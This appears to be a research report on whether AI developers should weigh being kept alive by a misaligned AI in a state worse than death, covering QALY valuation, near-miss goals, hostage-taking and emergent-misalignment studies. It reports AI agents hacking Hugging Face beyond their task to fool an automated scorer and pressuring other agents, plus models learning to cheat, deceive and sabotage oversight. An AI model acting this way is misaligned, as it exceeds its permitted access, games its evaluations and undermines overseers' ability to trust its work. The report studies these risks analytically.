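# Fates worse than death in AI developers' personal expected-value reasoning

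## What a fate worse than death means for someone building AI

A handful of companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. Some of their employees accept that such a system could kill everyone, themselves included, but keep building it. One way to understand their choice is as a gamble, judged by what they personally could gain or lose. If the system works, the developer may gain money, influence and perhaps a much longer and healthier life. If it fails in the way people usually describe, the developer dies along with everybody else, which is the worst outcome in this gamble.

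Death may not be the worst outcome a developer faces. A powerful AI could end up with an objective that concerns people in some distorted form, and keep some of them, possibly including the developer, alive in a condition they would consider worse than death. "Developer" or "builder" here means anyone who helps create a frontier AI system (one of the most capable of its day), from a staff researcher to a chief executive. These people have very unequal influence over what a company does, but they would all face the same outcome.

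### Casualties and targets

An AI is misaligned when the objective it pursues differs from the one people wanted. This can happen because the builders rewarded the wrong thing, or because they asked for the right thing and the system learned something else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, warns that even a perfect specification doesn't guarantee that the AI will care about what humans want.

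In the usual story of how misalignment kills people, the AI has no interest in people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found 14 chains of this sort among 12 speakers. They run roughly as follows. An AI becomes far more capable than humans and pursues goals of its own. Whatever those goals are, resources and its own survival help achieve them. Most possible goals have no place for humans, so the AI pushes humanity aside, and people die.

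The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." A *Book Review* of Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* compares the result to the extinction of woolly mammoths and moas, which was a byproduct of humans pursuing their own goals. Anyone such an AI kills or harms is a casualty of its indifference. It has a use for the person's atoms, but its plans don't require the person to stay alive.

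People are in a different position when an AI's goal depends on them. Suppose a company trains a system by rewarding it whenever its overseers, the staff who judge its work, show signs of approval. The company hopes it will learn to do what the overseers would endorse, but the system may instead learn to value the signs themselves, such as high ratings, pleased messages and smiles on a camera feed. If it later becomes powerful enough to arrange the world to suit that goal, it has a reason to keep the overseers alive and control the conditions under which they respond, but the goal does not include their wellbeing. Prinzing notes in *Friendly superintelligent AI* that most final goals one could give an AI allow perverse ways of meeting them, and controlling the overseers to produce signs of approval would be one.

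A person can become a target even if the AI's final goal doesn't mention anyone, because their condition may be useful to its strategy. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) retells a television plot in which an operator keeps a digital copy of a woman in long isolation until she agrees to run her owner's household. The operator wants her to comply and bears her no malice. An AI could have the same sort of reason to keep a person in a bad state, without hating them. In general, then, a target is a person whose condition an AI's objective or strategy refers to, which gives the AI a reason to keep them in some state.

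That state could be pleasant. An AI that needed sincere approval might pamper its overseers for centuries. Or it might satisfy the same objective with something easier to obtain, such as a recording or a number in its own memory, and the overseers would then be casualties after all. An objective that refers to people can even require their death. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an AI instructed to minimise human suffering over time. Because humans always find some way to suffer, the optimal plan is to end the human race as soon as possible.

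Several specific things must go wrong before an AI subjects a developer to a fate worse than death. The AI's objective or strategy must refer to the developer, it must favour keeping the developer alive, and the resulting life must be one the developer would rather not have. This report calls that the targeted outcome. It could result from a near miss, which is an objective that comes close to human values but errs in a way that makes the result worse than indifference would have been. An objective that valued long human lives but gave no weight to whether people wanted to go on living would be a near miss.

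### Putting the gamble into numbers

Expected value is the standard tool for choosing between uncertain prospects. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of winning 10 or losing 4 has an expected value of 3. Personal expected value counts only what each outcome is worth to the person choosing. Few people are that selfish, but the measure is a useful test because if a gamble is bad even for the gambler, one can argue against it without appealing to altruism.

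The sum needs a unit, such as the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which health economists use to combine the length of a life with how good it is. Each state of health gets a weight, with 1 for perfect health and 0 for being dead. *People in states worse than dead* (Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues, 2018) explains that the QALYs for each state are its weight multiplied by the time a person spends in it, and that the person's total is the sum across all states. Ten years at 0.8 followed by five years at 0.4 come to 10 QALYs.

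The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the decision from the standpoint of people alive now. He thinks they are more like a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, because they are going to die anyway. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because the player would be fine if he put the gun down.

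His simplest model has two outcomes. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. Write V0 for the quality-adjusted years that a person expects without superintelligence, V1 for those after a successful launch, and p for the probability that the launch kills them. If every year is equally good, launching raises a person's expected QALYs when

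(1 − p) × V1 > V0, that is, (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40.

At a 20% risk of death, the left side is 1,120 and the right side is 40. The two sides are equal only when p reaches about 97%. That threshold is high almost entirely because the prize is so large. If success meant 60 years of life instead of 1,400, launching would be a bad bet at any risk of death above one in three. Bostrom goes on to the harder question of when to launch, but the two-outcome case already shows the structure of the gamble.

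In that model, the person can lose at most 40 years. Death adds p × 0 to the sum, so a higher chance of dying makes the good outcome less likely but never pulls the total below zero, since Bostrom gives life before and after the launch a positive quality weight and treats failure as immediate death. This is a fair way to model the risk that most people have in mind, but it cannot represent the targeted outcome. For that, the sum needs two more quantities: s, the probability that a launch leads to the targeted outcome, and L, the size of the loss below death, in QALYs. Together they add the term −s × L, which the two-outcome version lacks.

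### Why death is zero, and what lies under it

Death has a value of zero partly because a dead person lives no further years, and any weight multiplied by zero years is zero. The other reason is a convention about the scale of weights, which *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) traces to an influential health index from 1970. That index scored people on their ability to carry out daily activities and defined death as a total absence of function, so nothing could score lower than death. Two years later, George Torrance and colleagues kept death at 0 and full health at 1 but allowed negative values for any fates "worse than death". Under their scheme, ten years at a weight of −0.5 count as −5 QALYs. Since then, the scale has had a maximum at full health but no agreed minimum.

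Sampson and his co-authors regard the choice of death as the zero point as arbitrary, and in *Is anchoring at ‘dead’ a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?* (2024) they again dispute that QALYs need it. Health economists still debate this, but it matters less for the developer's gamble. Adding the same number to the value of every outcome does not change the ranking of the options, just as switching from Celsius to Kelvin does not change which of two days is warmer. The gamble does depend on whether any outcome is worse than death, and how much worse.

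*What if 0 is not equal to 0?* points out that two people may both assign 0 to being dead and still have quite different attitudes towards it. Two developers could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the gamble, without either being mistaken.

In health economics, the people who rate health states are often members of the general public, who have to imagine states they have never been in. Bernfort and colleagues applied British weights based on such ratings to a postal survey of Swedes aged 65 and over. Of 6,611 respondents, 1.8% were in states that the weights put below death. Yet about 45% of this group described themselves as happy or fairly happy. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, similarly objects to negative QALYs because patients in such states usually consider their lives well worth living.

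This is why a fate worse than death has to mean a continued existence that the person in it, not just a stranger, would rate below dying at once. The definition is hard for developers to apply, because they must guess in advance at a rating they could give properly only while living in that state. The Swedish answers suggest that people can be too gloomy when they imagine a bad state, but I would not take much comfort from that.

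Those respondents were ill and old but could still adjust their lives to suit themselves, which might be impossible for a person whom an AI held in one fixed state.

### Worse for one person, worse for the world

Daniel sorts risks by scope (how many individuals they affect) and severity (how bad they are for each one). A fatal car crash has personal scope and terminal severity. Lifelong mistreatment with no escape has the same scope, and he suggests it is arguably more severe. The targeted outcome belongs in the same category as that mistreatment. A suffering risk, or s-risk, concerns the world at large and ranks highest in both scope and severity. It involves severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. It need not involve anyone alive today, because the victims could be digital minds that do not exist yet.

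Yudkowsky uses a different benchmark, which is quick death for everyone. His term "hyperexistential risk" covers any AI outcome worse than that, and he advises keeping AI designs well away from those that could produce such an outcome.

Each of these can occur without the others:

- An AI holds a single developer in a state worse than death while the rest of humanity flourishes. For the developer the launch was a disaster, but the world is better off than if everyone had died, and nothing cosmic has happened.
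- Suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness the other three quarters, a case that Daniel raises. This is an s-risk come true. Anyone who thinks that the happiness outweighs the suffering will still prefer it to extinction, and every developer now alive might be among the happy.
- An AI kills its builders on the first day and keeps everybody else on Earth alive for some decades in misery. That is worse than quick universal death, yet it falls far short of cosmic scale, and the builders themselves merely died.

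Only the first case counts as worse than death in a developer's personal expected value. A purely self-interested developer would give no weight to an s-risk that began after their own death, however vast.

### The choices at stake

Developers influence how fast their company races its rivals, when it deploys a system, and how cautious it is. Caution here means testing, security, redesign and delay, which cost the company money and reduce its lead. A chief executive can change speed, deployment and caution directly, while a staff researcher mostly decides what to work on, what to object to and whether to stay.

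The kind of caution matters as well as the amount. A developer who fears only death might take different precautions from one who also fears surviving as a target. Daniel offers a toy example: an AI that reliably shut itself down after 1,000 years would do little to prevent extinction, but would end suffering that might otherwise last much longer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* holds that aligning AI with human intent seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks.

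Should the possibility of a targeted outcome change any of these choices for a developer who considers only their own expected value? Do people in the laboratories take that possibility into account when they choose? These are separate questions, because staff who ignore the possibility may lose nothing, if s × L is small enough, or may be leaving out the largest term in the sum.

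## How likely it is that a builder becomes a target

Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to estimate s, the probability that a launch leaves a developer alive in a state worse than death. One can still list the ways this might happen and work out what each would require. An AI might target its builders in particular, or everyone alive. It might also harm only minds that do not exist yet, which would not affect s.

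### Errors in the goal itself

Brian Tomasik, who studies ways to reduce suffering, describes two near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering. In one, which he calls SignFlip, an AI contains a function V that perfectly scores every possible future by what humanity values. Its makers tell it to bring about the future with the highest score. Then a cosmic ray strikes a memory cell, or a programmer misplaces a minus sign, and the AI pursues −V instead, working towards the future that people would rate lowest. The error is so harmful because V is accurate. If the sign flipped in an AI that valued paperclips, it would merely avoid making paperclips.

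Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, but he points to a human mistake with the same structure, in which a reply with one small error was more dangerous than gibberish would have been. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked the IT staff whether a suspicious email was real. The man who replied says he meant to write "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account.

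Tomasik considers his other case, MisconfiguredMinds, slightly more realistic. In it, people ask an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures it makes suffer from severe mental illness. Because this suffering is a side effect and not something the AI is trying to increase, he expects it to be far less concentrated than in SignFlip.

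SignFlip is much worse for a developer than MisconfiguredMinds. Human values include the wellbeing of people alive today, so an AI that pursued −V would have a reason to make all of them worse off, including its builders. In MisconfiguredMinds, the suffering would fall mostly on new minds, and it could fill galaxies while every developer was dead or comfortable. A developer would become a target only if the AI also applied its mistaken idea of happiness to existing people, for example by altering their brains.

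A sign flip seems possible only because the two designs are so similar. This is the central concern of *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. An AI that holds a complete description of what people want also implicitly holds a description of what they most want to avoid, and one small fault could swap the two.

### Goals that refer to the overseers

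An AI that valued its overseers' smiles and high ratings would single out builders more than most AIs would, but the overseers might not be builders. AI companies collect ratings from large numbers of contractors and from other AI models. If an AI came to value high ratings from whoever gave them during training, a chief executive who had never rated an answer would not be a target. If another AI had given the ratings, no human would be. The goal could also widen during training to approval from people in general, which would make everybody a target.

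Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, touches on this wider version in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He imagines an AI that rewires everybody's brain to make them approve of it, though he considers this unlikely. He counts it as a form of death, because people could become very different persons or end up in a condition they would consider as bad as death or worse. This scenario fits awkwardly with a definition of a fate worse than death that relies on the judgement of the person living through it, because a developer rewired to be delighted would rate the result highly, however much they dread it now.

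An AI could also target its builders out of spite. Human writing is full of people who want to hurt those who wronged them, and an AI trained on it could imitate that pattern without feeling anything. If it treated confinement, retraining and attempts at shutdown as wrongs, the staff responsible would be the obvious targets. Spite might also arise as a strategy, because a reputation for punishing opponents can deter others. In that case, the AI could stop once it had no opponents left, unless it also valued the punishment itself.

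### People as a means to something else

An AI can have a use for people even when its final goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligence might simulate human minds in enough detail to make them conscious, to learn how people think. Tomasik writes on the website Reducing Suffering that a paperclip-making AI would have no qualms about simulating people in great pain if that helped its calculations.

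An AI that wanted to understand human psychology in general could simulate generic minds, and would be very unlikely to simulate a particular developer by chance. It would have more reason to model its own overseers closely, at least while they could still shut it down. Even then, the victim would be a copy, whose suffering would count in the developer's personal expected value only if the developer regarded the copy as themselves. The AI would also have an incentive to end its simulations early, because they use computing power that it could use for its real goal. A sufficiently intelligent system might also predict people well enough without simulating anything conscious.

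If an AI cares about humans, a rival could try to get what it wants from that AI by threatening to put people in a terrible state. If the caring AI held a full description of V and gave in to threats, its enemies would have a reason to threaten the future that V scores lowest, which is the danger Arbital describes. Greenblatt also mentions threats as a motive for harming people, and thinks they would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

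For this to happen, a developer must first make an AI that cares about people, a rival AI must become powerful before that AI can stop it, and the rival must prefer blackmail to fighting, trade or deception. If the hostages are simulations, the rival must also convince the caring AI that they are conscious. AIs that foresee such threats have a reason to hide what they care about, which makes it harder for a rival to choose hostages. The route therefore matters most in a world with dozens of powerful systems and no dominant one. The hostages could be anyone the caring AI values, but its developers would be especially useful hostages if it took orders from them or cared about them most.

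Misuse requires no technical failure. Whoever controls an obedient AI could order it to hurt people, out of cruelty or a belief that they deserve it. Many rulers have treated their personal enemies far worse than the general population, and advanced AI might widen that gap. If it becomes easy to give everyone a comfortable life, even a cruel ruler might mistreat only a few enemies. Developers could well be among them, particularly staff who tried to stop the ruler from taking control or the leaders of a defeated competitor, though a chief executive might equally be the ruler.

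Misuse is easier to believe than a near miss because the psychology behind it is familiar. But misuse requires a powerful AI that reliably obeys, and if alignment is as hard as many researchers fear, no one may ever build one.

### The case for expecting indifference

Very few of the goals an AI could have involve people. A goal either involves people or does not, but that doesn't make each possibility 50% likely, because the same reasoning would give a 50% chance that the goal involves paperclips, prime numbers or anything else.

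Even fewer goals lead to fates worse than death. Arbital explains that most simple goals would have an AI rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills people. To do worse, the AI has to seek out, or at least identify, the particular states that people rate below death. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion from the time of GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019), one participant observes that even SignFlip requires nearly everything about the AI to be right except the sign. The AI must have a correct description of human values and be good at optimising for them, or it would just use people as fuel and building material.

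An AI whose goal mentions people may not need real ones to achieve it, since a crude simulation can supply constant praise. One reader of the notes from Redwood Research guessed that if an AI took over with some trace of human-related goals, the result would be crude simulated humans of this sort 99% of the time, but said the number was made up. Nobody would suffer in that outcome if the simulations were too simple to feel anything.

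Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would use well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. But an AI that is equally satisfied with a substitute has no reason to use even that much. He also expects that an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the particular humans alive now.

Most safety researchers who worry about catastrophe write about extinction, and those who study suffering mostly write about future minds or animals. A developer who defers to them should lower s, but it is hard to say by how much. Researchers may neglect the condition of surviving humans because they think it is unlikely to be terrible, or because hardly anyone has looked into it.

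They also don't agree that a takeover would kill everyone. Greenblatt thinks that if misaligned AIs seize power, about half of the people alive at the time will die, and the chance of extinction is about 25%. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%. These estimates affect s because only people who survive can end up in the targeted outcome.

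Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because sparing people would take so little. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to do so, either because they care slightly or because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough.

A reader of the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that stronger preferences usually outweigh a slight one. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Similarly, an AI with a slight preference for keeping the Earth as it is might still prefer one more galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on such a preference, and that even people who like to maximise the good would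 not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

The same reader made another point, more directly relevant to s, that if small motives matter, odd ones do too. For example, an AI might want to make the Earth more law-abiding, or to create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt agreed that such motives can't be ruled out. Most of them would probably lead an AI to kill people or leave them unharmed. But if an AI could care slightly about humans, which is what makes survival plausible, it could also care about them in a way that harms them.

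### Evidence from real systems

All this assumes that an AI's goal is something like a random draw from the possible goals, but companies do not choose goals that way. They train a system on human writing and then reward it for doing tasks that people want done. When such systems fail, they tend to pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as a high test score. Greenblatt lists this among the ways an AI could acquire motives about people, since humans are prominent in its training.

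This reply gives some reason to think an AI's goal is more likely to refer to humans or to something like humans. It gives less support to the later steps, because an AI with such a goal might still accept substitutes for real people. Partly successful alignment work could also make near misses more likely.

OpenAI has already had a sign flip. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were using human ratings to train a language model when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed a penalty that kept the model close to natural language. As a result, the model wrote fluently but produced only the sort of text that raters were told to score lowest. OpenAI described the result as "maximally bad output" in an account that *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* quotes.

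The model pursued the reverse of what its makers wanted, so this case comes closest to an AI having harm as a goal. But its objective concerned the content of text, not anyone's wellbeing, and OpenAI simply turned it off.

Researchers have since reversed rewards on purpose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models using a language-model grader that rewarded wrong answers. The trained models, which already knew a great deal about the world, stayed coherent. All except the one trained on health advice eventually learned to satisfy the grader almost completely, and many became harmful in areas unrelated to their training. Some adopted a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

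Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case about 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans.

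Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four openly available models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another language model judged between 17% and 35% of the answers to be misaligned, depending on the fine-tuned model and the subject. After fine-tuning on good advice in the same subjects, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

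It is less clear how many of these answers express a wish to harm people. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, but also if it promotes anything illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Those suggestions show no particular interest in anyone's suffering. Only about 18% of the study's 44 test prompts were about power or opinions of humans. Models trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

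We can learn more about how a builder might become a target from the source of the behaviour. Both teams looked inside the models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Wang and colleagues found one for a toxic character, and when they strengthened it, GPT-4o's answers read like a comic villain's. Vetter and colleagues strengthened a similar feature in a well-behaved model and got misaligned answers 62% of the time. Another feature led a model to output "One world, one people, all worshipping me". They then searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation.

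So when these models gave misaligned answers, they often imitated characters from human writing, many of whom want power over people. This is good evidence against treating AI goals as random, but it doesn't show that the models have those characters' goals. The models were answering questions, not carrying out plans, and fine-tuning them on the human-written documents did not reliably produce the effect. Producing it reliably took question-and-answer pairs that another AI had written from the same material, and even models trained on those pairs gave misaligned answers at most about 11% of the time.

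The villainous character is also unstable. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful material, and some versions gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. A settled wish to hurt people would presumably show up more consistently.

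Training errors like those in ordinary development have had a different effect. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. This behavior looks more like dishonesty in pursuit of a reward than malice.

The same is true of a much larger incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which were mistakenly impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and analysed over a thousand records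 of the agents' actions and reasoning. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.) They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because it seemed useful to the group. They harmed Hugging Face because they had a use for its data, not because they wanted to harm it. Some agents did use harm as a means to an end when they pressured others into risky experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks, but the victims were other AI agents.

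For a developer worried about an AI that values approval, the incident is mildly reassuring. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they targeted the mechanism that produced it. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, whenever the agents reasoned about altering their own records, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, never people. But if a person had been doing the scoring, the same effort to pass would have been directed at that person.

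### What the estimates measure

There are very few numbers that bear on s, and they refer to different events.

| Estimate | Event | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten (Daniel Kokotajlo) | A powerful AI pursues the reverse of human values | None | A similar bug has already happened once |
| Under 1 in a million (another participant in the same discussion) | An AI kills everyone before anyone notices the error | Developers train it from scratch on a reversed objective | Experience of failed training runs |
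| Below 1 in 10^60 | An AI's goal involves keeping human minds in existence | Simplicity alone sets the odds | An assumed description of over 200 bits |
| 8% (Redwood Research) | Motives that concern people directly lead to many deaths | Misaligned AIs take over | Personal judgement |

In the discussion of OpenAI's bug, Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, began with an estimate of around 1 in 3,000. Another participant argued that developers would notice a reversed reward early, while the system was still weak, and turn it off. Kokotajlo then cut his estimate tenfold, but no further, because an important AI might learn faster than people expect or its makers might be grossly negligent. He reasoned that the bug had already occurred at a major company and that greater care in future might reduce the odds only about tenfold. This is a sensible way to start, but a single harmless case is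 very weak evidence about a system powerful enough to resist being turned off.

The other participant's figure is for a different event, so it is not a rival estimate. It covers an AI that starts out knowing nothing and trains on a reversed objective. In their experience, such an AI usually fails to learn at all. They thought the bug was more plausible in an AI that already knew a lot about the world, was then given a goal as code, and interpreted that code literally, but they doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

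Current models fall between the two descriptions. They learn about the world first, and companies then shape their behaviour through more training rather than by inserting a formula. The experiments with a reversed grader suggest that such a model can learn from a reversed reward without becoming useless, so failure to learn offers less protection than it seemed to in the days of GPT-2, although early detection still helps.

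The figure of 1 in 10^60 comes from a formal version of the case for indifference. One can measure how complex something is by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that would produce it. A standard rule, the Solomonoff prior, halves the probability for each additional bit. If it takes more than 200 bits to describe an AI that keeps human minds in existence, the probability is below

2^−200 ≈ 6 × 10^−61.

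Kokotajlo's estimate of 1 in 30,000 is some 55 orders of magnitude higher. On the same scale, it corresponds to about 15 bits, at least 185 fewer than in the complexity argument. Those extra bits describe human minds. The complexity argument includes all of them, as though nobody had designed the AI, while Kokotajlo starts from developers who have already worked hard to get an understanding of human values into the machine. Once V is there, a single bit is enough to turn it into −V.

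That makes the complexity figure a poor guide to systems that people train on human data. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot that writes fluent English would be practically impossible, since a description of English takes far more than 200 bits. The argument still counts against the idea that an AI would come to care about particular living people with nothing in its training to point it towards them.

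Neither number covers an AI that values approval or learns to be spiteful, a rival that takes hostages, or a human who gives cruel orders. Greenblatt's 8% is broader because it covers any motive that concerns people directly, including threats. But it is the chance of many deaths, and he counts only some fates worse than death as deaths. He notes that other such fates are possible, so the 8% is not an upper limit on s even if a takeover is certain.

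It can still show what is missing. Suppose that the chance of a takeover after launch is 10%, and that one in a hundred of the cases behind Greenblatt's 8% would leave a given developer alive in a state worse than death. Then this part of s is

0.10 × 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.00008, or 1 in 12,500.

That falls within Kokotajlo's range, but only because it uses an invented figure of one in a hundred. With one in a million instead, the result is 1 in 125 million, and developers have no evidence so far, from experiments or incidents, about which figure is closer to the truth.

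## Putting a value on an outcome below death

The other unknown in the term −s × L is the size of the loss. L has two parts: depth, which is how far below zero each year lies, and duration, which is how many such years there are. If every year is equally bad,

L = depth × duration.

This loss comes on top of the 40 or so ordinary years that the developer also loses, as in any failed launch.

Duration can matter far more than depth, because an AI could extend it much further. Today, someone in terrible health eventually dies of their condition or of old age. The medicine that could keep people alive for 1,400 years after a successful launch could also keep a target alive, if the AI had a use for them. At a depth of 0.5, L is 5 for ten years and 500,000 for a million years.

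Even a small chance of a very long duration can make up most of the total. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an AI loses interest in its target after ten years, and a 1% chance that it keeps them for a million. At a depth of 1, the average loss is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,010 QALYs,

and the unlikely case accounts for all but about 10 of them. On the other hand, an AI might keep its overseers for only a few months, until it could replace them with a recording. L would then be less than 1, and the developer's main loss would be the ordinary one of dying early.

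### Trading years of life

Health economists measure how bad a state of health is by asking people how much life they would give up to avoid it. In Britain, the states usually come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme ones, giving 3,125 possible states. For *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) interviewed a random sample of the English public and used their answers to put a value on every state.

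The main task in these interviews was a time trade-off. Participants compared ten years in a given state followed by death (Life B) with a shorter life in full health (Life A). A computer program varied the length of Life A until the participant thought the two lives were about equally good. If someone settled on five years, ten years in the state were worth five healthy ones to them, so the state's value was 5/10 = 0.5.

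This doesn't work for a state worse than death, because Life A can't be shorter than zero years. When participants preferred no life at all to Life B, the program added ten healthy years, called lead time, to the start of both lives. Life B now consisted of ten healthy years followed by ten in the state. Suppose a participant considered this equal to a Life A of only five healthy years. The bad years must then have cancelled out five of the good ones. If V is the value of a year in the state,

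10 + 10 × V = 5, so V = −0.5.

The lowest possible answer was −1. A participant who gave up all the lead time thought ten healthy years followed by ten in the state would be no better than dying immediately. They might have been willing to give up more, but the task didn't allow it.

Britain now has three sets of these values. Dolan published the oldest in 1997, using an earlier, three-level version of the questionnaire. Its worst state has a value of −0.594, and about a third of its 243 states fall below zero. Devlin and colleagues used answers from 996 people and got much higher values. Their worst state, extreme problems in all five areas, has a value of −0.285, and only 5.1% of states fall below zero. The newest set, in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), comes from 1,200 interviews in 2023 and puts the same state at −0.567.

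NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, adopted the newest set as its official one in August 2026, having never moved to the milder one. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) explains that a review for the government questioned how some of the earlier interviews were conducted and how the analysis treated contradictory answers, although the review's findings remain contested. The paper also applies both sets to a survey of 7,169 adults, of whom 1.2% fall below zero under the new values and 0.7% under the milder ones.

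For a developer estimating L, this twofold disagreement about the worst state matters less than the limit of −1.

### What lies below the bottom of the scale

An older form of the task had no such limit. People compared immediate death with a life split between the bad state and full health, and researchers adjusted the split until people were indifferent between the two. Suppose someone would accept three months in the bad state only with at least 9.75 years of full health. Then 0.25 × V + 9.75 = 0, so V = −39. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, note that this procedure could in principle produce any negative value, but in practice the shortest period offered set the limit.

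Researchers then rescaled the extreme answers so that none fell below −1, using rules that Janssen, Oppe and colleagues call arbitrary in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (2013). One rule replaces a value x with x/(1 − x), which turns −39 into −0.975 and −9 into −0.9, so two answers that differed more than fourfold end up almost the same.

The newer task avoids this rescaling, but some people clearly reach the lowest value it allows. When Janssen and colleagues tried it on 121 people in the Netherlands, answers for a severe state clustered at −1. An earlier study in four countries had allowed values down to −2, and nine respondents, about 11%, valued the same state below −1. It is hard to say how low people would have gone without a limit. People also tended to trade away more time when the task gave them more to trade, so its design may account for part of any very low score.

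Other people don't rate any health state in the questionnaire as worse than death. In *A new method for valuing health*, 18 of 76 respondents never preferred immediate death to living ten years in any state they considered, including the worst. Fourteen of those 18 could not think of any health problem that would make them prefer immediate death.

Most of these studies ask members of the public, but seriously ill people also rate some states below death. Between July 2015 and March 2016, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania to rate various conditions on a five-point scale, from worse than death to much better than death (*States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses*, 2016). According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 68.9% rated incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 67.2%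 said the same of needing a breathing tube to live, and 53.9% of needing care around the clock. More than 70% thought life in a wheelchair would be somewhat or much better than death.

In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death*, Rubin urges caution about these answers because most of the patients were not in the states they were rating, and a question about a single problem can make people forget the rest of life. The scale also recorded only whether a state was worse than death, not how much worse.

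### How much happiness makes up for suffering

Another way to estimate depth is to ask how many good years would make up for one bad one. If the answer is 100, a bad year counts as −100 on a scale where a good year counts as 1.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans online a version of this question. In their first experiment, 474 people imagined a world where everyone was either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. On average, they thought about 76% of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Some participants instead considered lives that mixed the two, and they thought 75% of the time would have to be happy.

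This ratio might mean that people give suffering extra weight, or just that they imagine torture as more intense than love. The researchers therefore told another 278 people that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average answer fell to about 61%, or roughly 1.5 to 1, and the most common answer was 51%. On average, people still gave suffering some extra weight, but a large minority gave it almost none.

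Neither ratio is much use for calculating L, and another experiment by Caviola and colleagues helps explain why. Its 356 participants were given a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with mild unhappiness at −1 and mild happiness at +1. When the happy people were only mildly happy and the unhappy ones were suffering extremely, participants wanted about 82% to be happy, or fewer than five happy people for each unhappy one. Taken literally, the scale would require 99% to be happy, because it takes 100 people at +1 to balance one at −100. The participants evidently weren't multiplying the intensity of people's happiness or suffering by the number of people, as a calculation of L must.

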